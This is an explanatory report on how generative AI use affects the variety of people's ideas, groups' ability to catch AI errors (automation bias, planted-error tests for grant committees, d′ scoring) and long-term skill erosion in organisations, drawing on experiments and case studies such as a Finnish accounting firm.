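De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 19 studies comparing people who used AI with people who didn't, and found that the AI users' work was more alike. A shorter version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small effect of 0.334 standard deviations. The effect was larger in tasks with specific constraints than in open-ended ones. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives improving public transport as an example of a constrained task and listing creative uses for a paperclip as an open-ended one. Deciding how to divide a research budget is closer to the transport task, so committees may face the larger effect.

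How people use the AI also matters. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, had 486 people think of new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. Some worked alone. Others wrote a first idea, and then either the AI rewrote it (model-led use) or they developed it themselves with the AI's help (human-led use). In one human-led version, the AI offered suggestions, and in the other, it offered alternatives based on analogies and then asked questions.

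Experts from the car industry rated the final ideas. Before and after the AI helped, the researchers also measured how far each person's idea was from the average of all the first ideas in the same condition.

| What the AI did | Quality compared with no AI (standard deviations) | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the idea | +0.55 | −0.09 |
| Offered suggestions | +0.13 (not significant) | −0.03 |
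| Offered analogies and asked questions | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Having the AI rewrite people's ideas produced the best ideas but made them more alike, while having it ask questions improved quality somewhat less and made the ideas more varied. In a sample of 20 conversations, 90% of people whose idea the AI rewrote accepted the new version without developing it further. People who answered questions found the task more demanding. They had also received three alternative ideas from the AI, so the questions alone may not explain the gains in quality and variety. A second experiment, with 640 people and a product-design task, supported the same conclusions.

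All these results concern individuals. Huang and colleagues studied groups. They randomly assigned 148 teams of three to different schedules of access to the same AI. The teams searched for product ideas for 15 minutes, then spent 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones before a final review. Teams that had AI only during the search ended it with about 20 distinct ideas, compared with about 4 for teams without AI. They cut these down to fewer than three proposals, which experts rated 0.83 standard deviations more creative than those from teams without AI.

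Teams that had AI only in the selection stage were not detectably more creative than teams without it. They submitted 73% more proposals, apparently because they added new ideas too late to compare them.

AI can therefore lengthen one committee's list even if it makes different committees' lists more alike. A funder with a single panel might reasonably welcome the longer list, but a funder that runs ten panels to get different views has more to lose from the lists becoming similar.

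### Individuals with AI and teams without it

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods company. They spent a day developing solutions to real problems in their own parts of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial and one technical specialist. Expert evaluators scored the solutions without knowing who had used AI.

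Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. So one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also seemed to replace some of a colleague's expertise. Without AI, technical specialists working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

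The people with AI used it throughout, so the experiment measured only their aided performance and does not show that anybody lost an ability. Pairs without AI still beat individuals without AI, so teamwork helped, as one would expect.

A loss could follow if the company reacted by replacing pairs with individuals. Its employees would then get less practice at developing ideas together.

In the experiment, each person or pair produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time (random choice would give 20%). *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that people may engage less deeply with ideas they developed with AI, or become less critical when the AI praises them. The AI users still ended up with better ideas because their five were better. A committee could show the same pattern, so an evaluator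 should score the quality of its list separately from how well it chooses from that list.

### Ideas produced after AI use ends

Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, argue that debate has focused on what AI adds to people's creative work and neglected what long use might take away. Measuring any such loss requires a withdrawal test, and two research teams have run one on idea generation.

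*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,100 people in total. The first tested divergent thinking, or producing many different ideas. In three rounds, people listed unusual uses for an everyday object. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o in each round, some saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and some had no AI. After playing a computer game for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object without help.

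People who had seen strategies then had less original ideas than people who never had AI, and each person's ideas were more alike. People who had seen the AI's ideas did not differ significantly from the no-AI group on either measure. Neither kind of help changed how many ideas people produced afterwards. One might have expected ready-made ideas to do more harm than advice on how to think. Perhaps people who had learned the strategies kept applying them to the new object, while people who had seen ideas for a shoe couldn't use them for a bottle.

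The second experiment tested convergent thinking, or finding the one right answer. People had to find a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". The share of problems solved was 10.6 percentage points lower among people who had earlier received hints from the AI than among people who never had AI (confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6).

Both tests took place about a minute after the AI's help, so they cannot show deskilling. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) waited longer in *When ChatGPT is gone*, which had 61 students do creative tasks every day for a week and again on day 30. About half of them used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6, and everyone worked without it on days 1, 7 and 30.

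On day 6, students using ChatGPT scored 39.8 for the novelty of the unusual uses they proposed for an object, compared with 14.8 for the other students. On day 7, without ChatGPT, they scored 17.6 and the others 13.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Their score fell sharply without ChatGPT, but there was no sign that having used it left them worse at the task than the other students. For day 30, the paper's text reports no difference in novelty, but one of its tables shows a small advantage for the students who had used ChatGPT.

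The ideas of students who had used ChatGPT did remain more alike than those of the other students. Before anybody used ChatGPT, average similarity was about the same in both groups, at 0.35 and 0.36. On day 30 it was 0.39 among the students who had used it and 0.33 among the others. With only about 30 students in each group, a few people with similar habits could produce a gap of this size.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that narrowing continues after people stop using AI, but they told Dolan that this evidence, which comes from a small number of studies, is preliminary. It suggests that narrowing sometimes persists, depending on the kind of help people had, but it is too early to assume that it lasts for months. These experiments tested individuals, who never had to agree on a list with anyone else.

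### Testing the grant committee

The evaluator needs past funding rounds where outside experts have already listed the problems worth discussing and rated the options. In one such round, two strong applications might propose nearly the same study, and a third might include equipment the funder already owns. She gives the members the full file without pointing out these problems.

1. Each member works alone, without AI, and lists the problems that the committee should discuss, in order, and the options it should consider.
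2. The members meet without AI and agree on an agenda and a list of options.
3. They see an AI's agenda and options for the same round, and may change their own.
4. They make the decision.

Members write their own lists first because seeing the AI's list could influence them. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which writers who consulted a language model before thinking of their own ideas converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterwards did not. The committee still has to see the AI's list before it starts choosing, or members may add the AI's options without comparing them.

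Separate lists also help explain a poor result, because they show whether nobody thought of a good option or somebody listed it privately but the committee left it off its own list.

After a year, the results might look like this, with hypothetical figures for the average committee of seven.

| Result without AI | Used AI for a year | Never used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Options that each member listed alone | 4 | 4 |
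| Distinct options from all seven members | 9 | 15 |
| Average distance between those options | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Distinct options that are also on the AI's list | 6 of 9 (67%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Important problems on the committee's agenda | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Both kinds of committee find six of the AI's options, but the committees that never used AI find nine others and the AI users only three, a net loss of six distinct options. Testing members one at a time would miss this loss, because each member still lists four options, but those who have used AI now tend to think of the same four. If the experts rate all six missing options as poor, the committee has lost variety but no useful choices.

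The evaluator can repeat the test every six months with a new funding round, and at the same times give it to committees that never use AI. Between tests, the committees that use AI should work as they normally do. If they wrote their own lists before every real meeting, the extra practice would make the effect of ordinary AI use harder to measure, though requiring such lists would be a sensible policy for a funder.

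The evidence is much weaker for agendas than for options. The experiments in this section gave people a task, such as designing a product or finding uses for an object, and did not ask a group to decide which problems to discuss, in what order or for how long. They therefore cannot show whether AI-drafted agendas weaken that ability. The closest evidence is the dataset on unmet needs that Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed, in which GPT-4's lists of problems were less varied than people's. This suggests that an AI-drafted agenda might concentrate on a few similar problems, but the dataset does not measure how well people set agendas after relying on one.

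A funder with many panels could study this directly by giving them all the same applications and an AI-drafted agenda, but randomly varying the order of the items. Suppose that, among panels that have never used AI, 55% fund a certain application when it comes early on the agenda and 40% when it comes late, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the gap is 30 points among panels that have used AI for a year, they have probably become more willing to let the agenda's order influence their decisions. The evaluator should also count how often members move, add or remove items, since a panel that corrects a bad agenda still controls it.

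## Testing whether a group catches the AI's mistakes

A committee that controls its agenda can still fund the wrong projects if it believes a false sentence in an AI summary. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator has to let the committee keep using the AI and know exactly where the AI is wrong.

### Missed problems and wrong advice

People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and an error of commission when they follow the system's wrong advice. For example, the grant committee makes an error of omission if the AI's summary doesn't mention that a budget counts the same salary twice and the committee funds the project without noticing the error. It makes an error of commission if the AI wrongly describes an applicant as ineligible and the committee rejects her without opening the eligibility form.

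Whole institutions can make the same mistake. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system (which was not AI) despite substantial evidence against it. As a result, 736 people who ran local branches faced wrongful prosecution.

The classic laboratory evidence comes from simulated flying. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on NASA-funded research, describes an experiment with 80 students. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map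 were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid, because it helped them with the other 88 events.

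The eight test flights lasted little more than an hour in total, so these errors are not deskilling. The students also didn't assume the aid was perfect. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* offers one explanation, based on attention, for both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately. The students had to divide their attention between the gauges and the joystick task. But students with the aid followed the target no more accurately than the others, so if the aid freed any of their attention, they don't seem to have used it on the joystick task.

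Expertise only partly protects people from an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online crowd workers answered questions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without explaining it, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the crowd workers 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

### What a second checker adds

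All these people worked alone, and one might expect a colleague to notice what they missed. If each person catches an error with probability c, and n people check independently, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

Students in Skitka's study followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, so they caught about 35%. Two people checking independently at that rate would together catch about 57%, and a committee of seven would catch about 95%.

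Skitka tested this with another 144 students, 48 of them working alone and 96 in crews of two. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the published version of the study, also concludes that crews and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

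The missing benefit is unlikely to be a statistical accident. If people working alone caught about 46% of the wrong instructions, which was the overall average, pairs whose members checked independently would have caught about 71%. A study of this size would very probably have detected that difference, though it could have missed a gain smaller than about one event in six. A bigger weakness is that the second crew member also had to work on 75 multiplication problems, which imitated a co-pilot's other duties. A colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more.

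The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Some participants were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others were told they must. A third group also heard about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference.

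None of this reduced errors of omission, probably because an unannounced event gives people no cue to check, while a wrong instruction at least gives them a moment to do so.

### Why two people miss the same error

The calculation above assumes that one person's mistakes say nothing about the other's. If each person misses an error with probability m, and their misses have a correlation of r, the chance that both miss it is

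m² + r × m(1 − m)

If each person misses 65% of the AI's errors (m = 65%), two people together catch 57% of them when their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 46% when r is 0.5, and 35% when r is 1, which is no more than one person catches alone.

Shared reliance on one source can create this correlation. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 1,894 people in a forecasting tournament. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Pairs who had received the same training were wrong together no more often than pairs with different training. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, so seeing the same forecasts may not fully explain the difference between teams. If it does, shared errors are a greater concern for seven committee members who read the same AI summary than for seven who took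 the same course on assessing applications.

Diffused responsibility is a different problem, in which each person checks less because someone or something else is also checking. The more Skitka's students agreed afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility, the more errors they tended to make, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Psychologists call a similar effect among human colleagues social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less than people working alone, and each found 25% fewer failures. Together, the pairs did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

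Whether a 25% drop cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how good each person is at catching errors. Someone who would catch 35% of errors alone catches 26% when loafing, but two such people catch 45% if they work independently. Someone who would catch 90% alone catches about 68% when loafing, and two such people working independently catch 89%, slightly less than one of them working alone.

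People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had people search circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards. Those who searched after the robot spotted fewer defects, according to Gizmodo.

A second checker can help much more than a little when the two people work separately. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated X-ray images for rare targets without AI. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs whose members could not see each other's marks found 71%, slightly more than expected from combining the results of two people working alone. These pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone. In a second experiment, the second person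 could see the first one's marks and spent less time searching, but pairs still found more targets than individuals.

A committee could copy the separate version by having members mark suspected errors before they talk. They would still all read the same AI summary, so they would be less independent than Cymek's pairs.

### Groups that discuss AI advice

Skitka's crews had seconds to react, whereas a committee has time to discuss an AI's advice. Experiments on whether such discussion helps groups catch the AI's mistakes have had mixed results.

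Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on the first nine and wrong on six of the last ten. Everyone first answered each puzzle alone. Then 22 students saw the AI's answer and made their final decision alone, while others decided in groups of four. The AI's answers led groups to abandon a correct answer significantly less often than they did individuals. Groups got 75% or 79% of the puzzles right, depending on whether they discussed each one before or after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 69% for individuals.

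The study is very small (the paper mentions six groups, although its statistics fit seven), so a few strong puzzle-solvers could have produced the result. Discussion also corrects mistakes that have nothing to do with AI, which makes it hard to tell whether groups resisted the AI or were just better at puzzles.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared 92 groups of two or three people with 93 individuals. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, after seeing the prediction of an algorithm that American courts have used. Groups followed the algorithm's wrong predictions more often than individuals did, 68% of the time compared with 53%. Groups also rejected fewer of its correct predictions, 24% compared with 37%, so overall accuracy was about the same. In the chat logs, many groups opened their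 discussion with the algorithm's prediction, and some that could not agree used it as a tiebreaker, which may explain why groups followed it more often.

Neither experiment used a real language model. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied nine teams of experienced quiz players who worked with AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, then gave its final one. Teams switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 43% before seeing the AIs' answers to 82% afterwards.

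The 1.7% figure overstates the teams' resistance because it also includes questions the AIs answered correctly. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. When one AI repeated a team's mistake, the team failed to switch to an available correct answer 64.5% of the time. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found a similar pattern among individuals. Agreement between several AIs made people rely on them too much, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform.

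| Study | Did people answer before seeing the advice? | Could they check the advice? | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | No | Yes, on the gauges and map | No better |
| Chiang and colleagues | No | No, the outcome was unknown | Misled more often |
| Natali and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by logic | Misled less often |
| Gor and colleagues | Yes | Partly, from clues and memory | No individuals to compare |

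Groups seem to resist wrong advice better when members have already committed to an answer and can show one another why the AI is wrong. This is only a plausible guess, because there are so few studies and they differ in their participants, time limits and stakes. If it is right, a grant committee may be fairly good at catching a false claim about a budget, because any member can point to the page that disproves it. The committee may be worse at rejecting a bad ranking of projects, because nobody can yet prove which one will succeed.

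There is less evidence from real work. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment where child-protection teams used an algorithm, and suggests that working in teams may have contributed to the algorithm's success. But everyone worked in teams, so the researchers could not compare them with individuals. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), one person worked with several AI agents on laboratory experiments, and the researchers logged who introduced each error and who caught it. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors in three experiments, often by looking at charts. The log could include only errors that somebody eventually found.

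### Planting the errors

Seeding errors solves that problem because the evaluator knows about every error she planted. She first has the AI summarise old applications, then carefully checks the summaries and corrects any mistakes before planting her own. Otherwise, a member who spots one of the AI's own mistakes would appear to have raised a false alarm.

She plants both kinds of error. For an omission, she deletes the sentence about the double-counted salary. For a commission, she changes "eligible" to "ineligible" or moves a weak application up the ranking. Each error should be serious enough to change a decision, and members must be able to find it with the documents they have. She tries the errors on people outside the committee and drops any that everybody or nobody finds. She also prepares a correct version of each item and draws lots to decide which version each committee sees.

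People look harder for errors when errors are more common. Cymek notes that searchers who seldom find a target often miss one when it does appear. Airports counter this by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans, which keeps screeners alert. But if an evaluator wants to know how a committee normally behaves, planting too many errors would make its members unusually suspicious. Natali and colleagues' simulated AI was wrong on almost a third of the puzzles, far more often than most committees would tolerate.

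Suppose one in twenty of the AI's real summaries contains a serious error. Planting errors at that rate puts two in a round of forty applications. A committee with four rounds a year would take two and a half years to see twenty planted errors, and if it caught ten, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 28% to 72%. A funder with twenty panels could collect forty results in one round, which is enough for a rough average across panels. To score a single committee, the evaluator needs a special session with more errors, which will probably overstate the committee's usual catch rate.

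Members should agree at the start of the year that some of their material may contain planted errors, without being told when. This warning may itself make them more careful, so every committee in the comparison needs to receive the same warning.

Old applications are the safest material, since no applicant's money depends on them. In a live round, the evaluator should plant errors only in invented applications. Changing a real applicant's summary is too risky, because members may keep a bad impression of the applicant even after learning that the claim was false. Someone outside the committee holds the list of invented applications, removes them from the ranking after the meeting, and asks the members to confirm the ranking of the real ones before the funder sends any letters.

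The evaluator debriefs the committee the same day. She shows members every planted error, including those they caught, and where in the file they could have found the correct information. She should report results for the committee as a whole and keep them out of anyone's appraisal. The debriefing will probably make members check more carefully for a while, so a second test soon afterwards would measure the debriefing's effect more than their usual habits.

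### Scoring hits and false alarms

A committee could catch every planted error by rejecting everything the AI writes. The score therefore has to include what it does with correct material:

hit rate H = planted errors caught / planted errors

false alarm rate F = correct items wrongly rejected / correct items

These match the usual terms in research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which lowers H, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which raises F. A standard formula combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct material:

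d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Most spreadsheets can calculate it. A d′ of 0 means the committee is as likely to reject correct items as wrong ones.

Suppose two committees each check 100 items, 20 of which contain planted errors, when they first receive the AI, and they get the same score. A year later, they take an equivalent test.

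| | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both committees at the start | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81 |
| First committee after a year | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | −0.13 + 1.96 = 1.83 |
| Second committee after a year | 9 of 20 (45%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | −0.13 + 1.28 = 1.16 |

Both committees' catch rates fell by 25 points. The first committee tells good material from bad as well as before but is now more reluctant to object. The second objects to correct items as often as before but is now worse at spotting wrong ones. If a committee catches every error or raises no false alarms, z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before calculating the rate.

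In the study by Chiang and colleagues, groups rejected 32% of the algorithm's wrong predictions and 24% of its correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.24 by the same formula. Individuals rejected 47% and 37%, for a d′ of about 0.26. These d′ values are rough because they are calculated from averages, but they suggest that groups and individuals were about equally bad at telling when the algorithm was wrong, and that groups were simply more willing to go along with it.

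A committee's rating of its own performance can't replace this score. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave some groups a chatbot that argued against the algorithm's predictions and answered members' replies. These groups relied on the algorithm more appropriately and made the best decisions in the experiment, but their members rated their own performance and teamwork lowest.

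### Why a catch rate falls

The second committee may have lost skill, or its members may have become complacent and stopped opening the original applications. The errors in the later test may also have been harder to find. This last possibility matters more as models improve, because an evaluator who bases planted errors on the AI's real mistakes will plant subtler ones each year.

To check for subtler errors, she gives the same summaries and files to committees that have never used AI in their work. She can also save some of the original errors for committees that have not seen them. To check for complacency, she tells members in an extra session that some summaries are wrong and has them compare every claim with the original. If they now find the errors, they still have the skill and had not been using it.

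Suppose the committee that used AI caught 70% of the old errors but catches only 45% of the new ones. Committees that never used AI also caught 70% of the old errors, but they catch only 62% of the new ones, whether or not they are told to compare every claim. When the committee that used AI is told to compare every claim, it catches 57%.

| Cause | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Subtler errors | Committees that never used AI fall from 70% to 62% | 8 |
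| Less checking | The catch rate rises from 45% to 57% when members have to check | 12 |
| Less skill | A gap between 57% and 62% remains | 5 |

The instruction may also make members quicker to object, so the evaluator should confirm that d′ rises along with the catch rate. Records of how people work provide further evidence. Cymek measured how long people searched and how much of each image they uncovered, separately from how many targets they found. For a committee, the evaluator could similarly record how many original applications members open and for how long. But members may open a file without reading it properly, and Skitka points out that people may also see contrary evidence and discount it.

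A group can also miss errors because its members overlook the same ones, or because it doesn't act on errors that some members noticed. If the seven members privately mark suspected errors before they meet, the evaluator can compare their marks with the committee's final corrections. Suppose each member catches 35% of the errors. If they did so independently, they would catch 95% between them, but together they mark only 60%, so they are overlooking many of the same ones. The committee then corrects just 45%, so at least one member noticed each of the other 15% but either kept quiet or failed to persuade the others. Assigning members different parts of the original files might reduce the overlap in what they miss. To help the committee correct more of the errors its members notice, the chair could read out every private mark and have the committee respond to it before voting.

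## Tracking know-how in organisations over months and years

A committee that catches most of its AI's errors this year may catch far fewer in five years, after some members have left and the rest have had little practice. Tests lasting an afternoon or a few months cannot reveal such a slow change. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that existing studies of individuals do not establish any decline that persists after the AI is removed. One of the most detailed accounts of an organisation losing an ability over several years is about accounting software rather than a language model.

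### An accounting firm that forgot a task

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees whose services include accounting for other businesses. The team's later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), covers the same case more fully.

The firm's accountants had to track how clients' buildings, machines and cars lost value. This is difficult in Finland because company accounts and tax follow different rules. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €20,000 in its accounts this year, but only €15,000 for tax. The accountant has to carry the €5,000 difference forward, perhaps for years, while tracking hundreds of other assets. If she loses track of it, the client's accounts and tax returns eventually stop matching, and the cause is hard to find.

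In 2008 the firm bought specialist software for this work. Staff entered what each asset had cost and how to write it off. The software then calculated both sets of figures, filled in the tax forms and prepared answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed.

The software worked so well that the accountants stopped checking it. They sent off tax reports without examining them, even though they were legally responsible for them. The software could explain its calculations, but they rarely looked at the explanations. The firm made one employee responsible for attending outside training and teaching the others. One accountant recalled tuning out during the internal sessions because the software already had the rules built in.

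In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to put the whole company on one platform. They did not realise how much of the work the old software had been doing. The accountants asked for some of its functions in the new system but could not list them all, because they did not know some of the steps existed. The employee who had attended the outside training disliked the decision and soon left.

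Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the differences between the two sets of write-offs, a task the old software had done automatically. The firm had to pay the software's maker to trace the errors and produce correct tax reports.

The accountants then relearned the task themselves. They compared new calculations with old client records, copied the software's tax form into a spreadsheet to work out its logic, and studied the law. They solved problems together and wrote manuals. Managers ran workshops and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, skills were clearly improving.

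The case includes both deskilling and never-skilling. One accountant had done the work by hand before the software arrived but had lost the ability. Another had only ever done it with the software, so she had never acquired the skill. The best-trained employee had also left, and together these gaps left the firm unable to do a task it had done for years.

### Four feedback loops

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with four feedback loops. They call work "mindful" when people know what each step does, keep up with the rules and check the results.

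| Loop | How it works | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | A hard task makes people work mindfully, so they improve and the task becomes easier | Rises |
| Reliance | A hard task makes people hand it to the software, which makes it easier at once | No direct effect |
| Individual erosion | Reliance makes people complacent, so they work less mindfully and lose skill, which makes the task harder for them | Falls |
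| Organisational erosion | Reliance improves the firm's results, so managers stop enforcing training and people work less mindfully | Falls |

Both erosion loops reinforce themselves, because people have another reason to rely on the software once a task has become harder for them. The loops can also continue unnoticed while the software works. The accountants had no reason to doubt their skills, since the tax office was accepting their reports.

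The loops are a plausible reading of what people said in interviews. They include no numbers, so they can't be used to predict how fast a skill will fade or how much training would preserve it. The researchers spoke to 16 people, 13 of them at the firm, and only four employees had experienced the loss themselves. The interviews began after the software had gone, and nobody tested the accountants' skills at any point. The firm used the software for seven years according to one paper and more than ten according to the other.

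A badly planned change of system may also have caused some of the trouble. Even a skilled accountant can miss a step if she assumes the new software performs it. The case shows that an organisation can lose an ability without noticing, but we can't estimate from it how often this happens, because the researchers found the problem by chance while studying automation more generally.

The accountants' software followed fixed rules and failed so seldom that they became complacent. A language model's mistakes are less predictable, which might keep people more alert. As AI models become more reliable, they become more comparable to the accountants' software.

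The firm may still have gained overall. For years its accountants had more time for other work, and the accounting manager said profit margins in his business were too thin to manage without automation. He also valued the knowledge his staff had regained, because they could now tell when a figure looked wrong.

### What pilots forget

Aviation researchers have spent much longer studying how automation affects skill, and they separate the physical skill of flying from the reasoning behind it. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next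 navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on also tended to do worse at these reasoning tasks. This might mean that people keep their reasoning skills if they closely follow what an automated system is doing, or that less able pilots are more easily distracted. The study compared skills at one date, so it can't show how good the pilots were before they relied on automation.

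Similarly, the accountants could still enter data and run a report, but they no longer knew which write-offs to report or why.

### Knowing who knows what

An organisation can also lose its transactive memory, or knowledge of who knows what, which lets people use far more information than any of them could remember alone. According to *Teamwork makes the dream work* (Rubin, 2025), psychologists first used the idea to explain how couples share the work of remembering, and later research found that transactive memory gives teams a clear advantage.

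Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, either in small groups or alone. A week later, everyone worked in a group. Groups whose members had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios than those whose members had trained alone. In a follow-up, Moreland and colleagues trained people in groups but then moved them to new ones, and the advantage disappeared. These people had received the same training as those who stayed together, but they no longer knew what their partners were good at.

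Questionnaires usually divide transactive memory into specialisation (members know different things), credibility (they trust one another's knowledge) and coordination (they combine it smoothly). *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) applied the same three parts to interviews with 14 people who regularly use generative AI at work. The interviewees had learned what the AI was good at, but it recognised their expertise only temporarily. They treated it as an expert yet felt they had to check its answers, and they had to start every exchange themselves. A colleague, by contrast, might remember that a coworker worked on the same problem last year.

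People may overrate how well they know their colleagues, so an evaluator should test that knowledge directly. For the grant committee, she chooses ten subjects that matter to its decisions, such as rural health care and trial statistics, and gives the seven members a short test to find out who knows most about each. For each subject, the other six then write down, without conferring, whom they would ask.

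map accuracy = correct names / all names given

If six committee members each name one person for each of ten subjects, they give 60 names. If 27 are correct, the committee's accuracy is 45%. Guessing among six colleagues would give about 17%. If similar committees that never used AI average 70%, the net loss is 25 percentage points.

She should also check whether members agree with one another. If five of them name the same wrong person, they share an outdated view of who knows what, perhaps because the real expert joined recently. If they all name different people, they have no shared view. Some members may say they would ask the AI, which is a good answer for trial statistics but a poor one for the closed clinics, because only one member knows about them.

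### Asking the AI in place of a colleague

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment in which one person with AI did about as well as two without it. This suggests why people might stop asking one another for help. Studies inside organisations have so far had mixed results.

For *AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in early 2023 at a software organisation whose teams work remotely, and interviewed ten of them again two years later. In 2023, people hoped that AI would coordinate projects, warn of delays and detect when a colleague had gone quiet. By 2025, they mainly used it on their own, for coding and writing. They also used it to take notes in meetings, but still relied on email and chat to find out what was going on.

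People showed some signs of needing one another less. One engineer said that his product manager could now build the visible part of an application with an AI coding assistant, without waiting for an engineer. He also said that a day's work now took about four hours, and that managers and teammates had come to expect this speed. Faster work might leave less time for questions, but the interviews did not measure how often people asked colleagues for help.

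*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, by Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some employees received an AI assistant that had been given the firm's own knowledge, while others worked as usual. After three months, those with the assistant had more connections in the firm's networks and exchanged knowledge more often than those without it. Specialists' importance as sources of knowledge grew more than generalists' did, while generalists had the largest increase in the number of projects completed.

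The researchers suggest that AI frees time for working with others and makes its users better people to ask for help. The experiment provides better causal evidence than the interviews, and it counts against the assumption that AI always isolates people. But colleagues without the assistant may have gone to those who had it to get the AI's answers, an effect that would shrink once everyone had one. The experiment also measured people while they were using the assistant, and their contact with colleagues might decline again if the firm took it away.

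The kind of AI may explain some of the difference. The software organisation used general tools such as ChatGPT, whereas the assistant in the experiment drew on the firm's own knowledge and might have led people to relevant colleagues.

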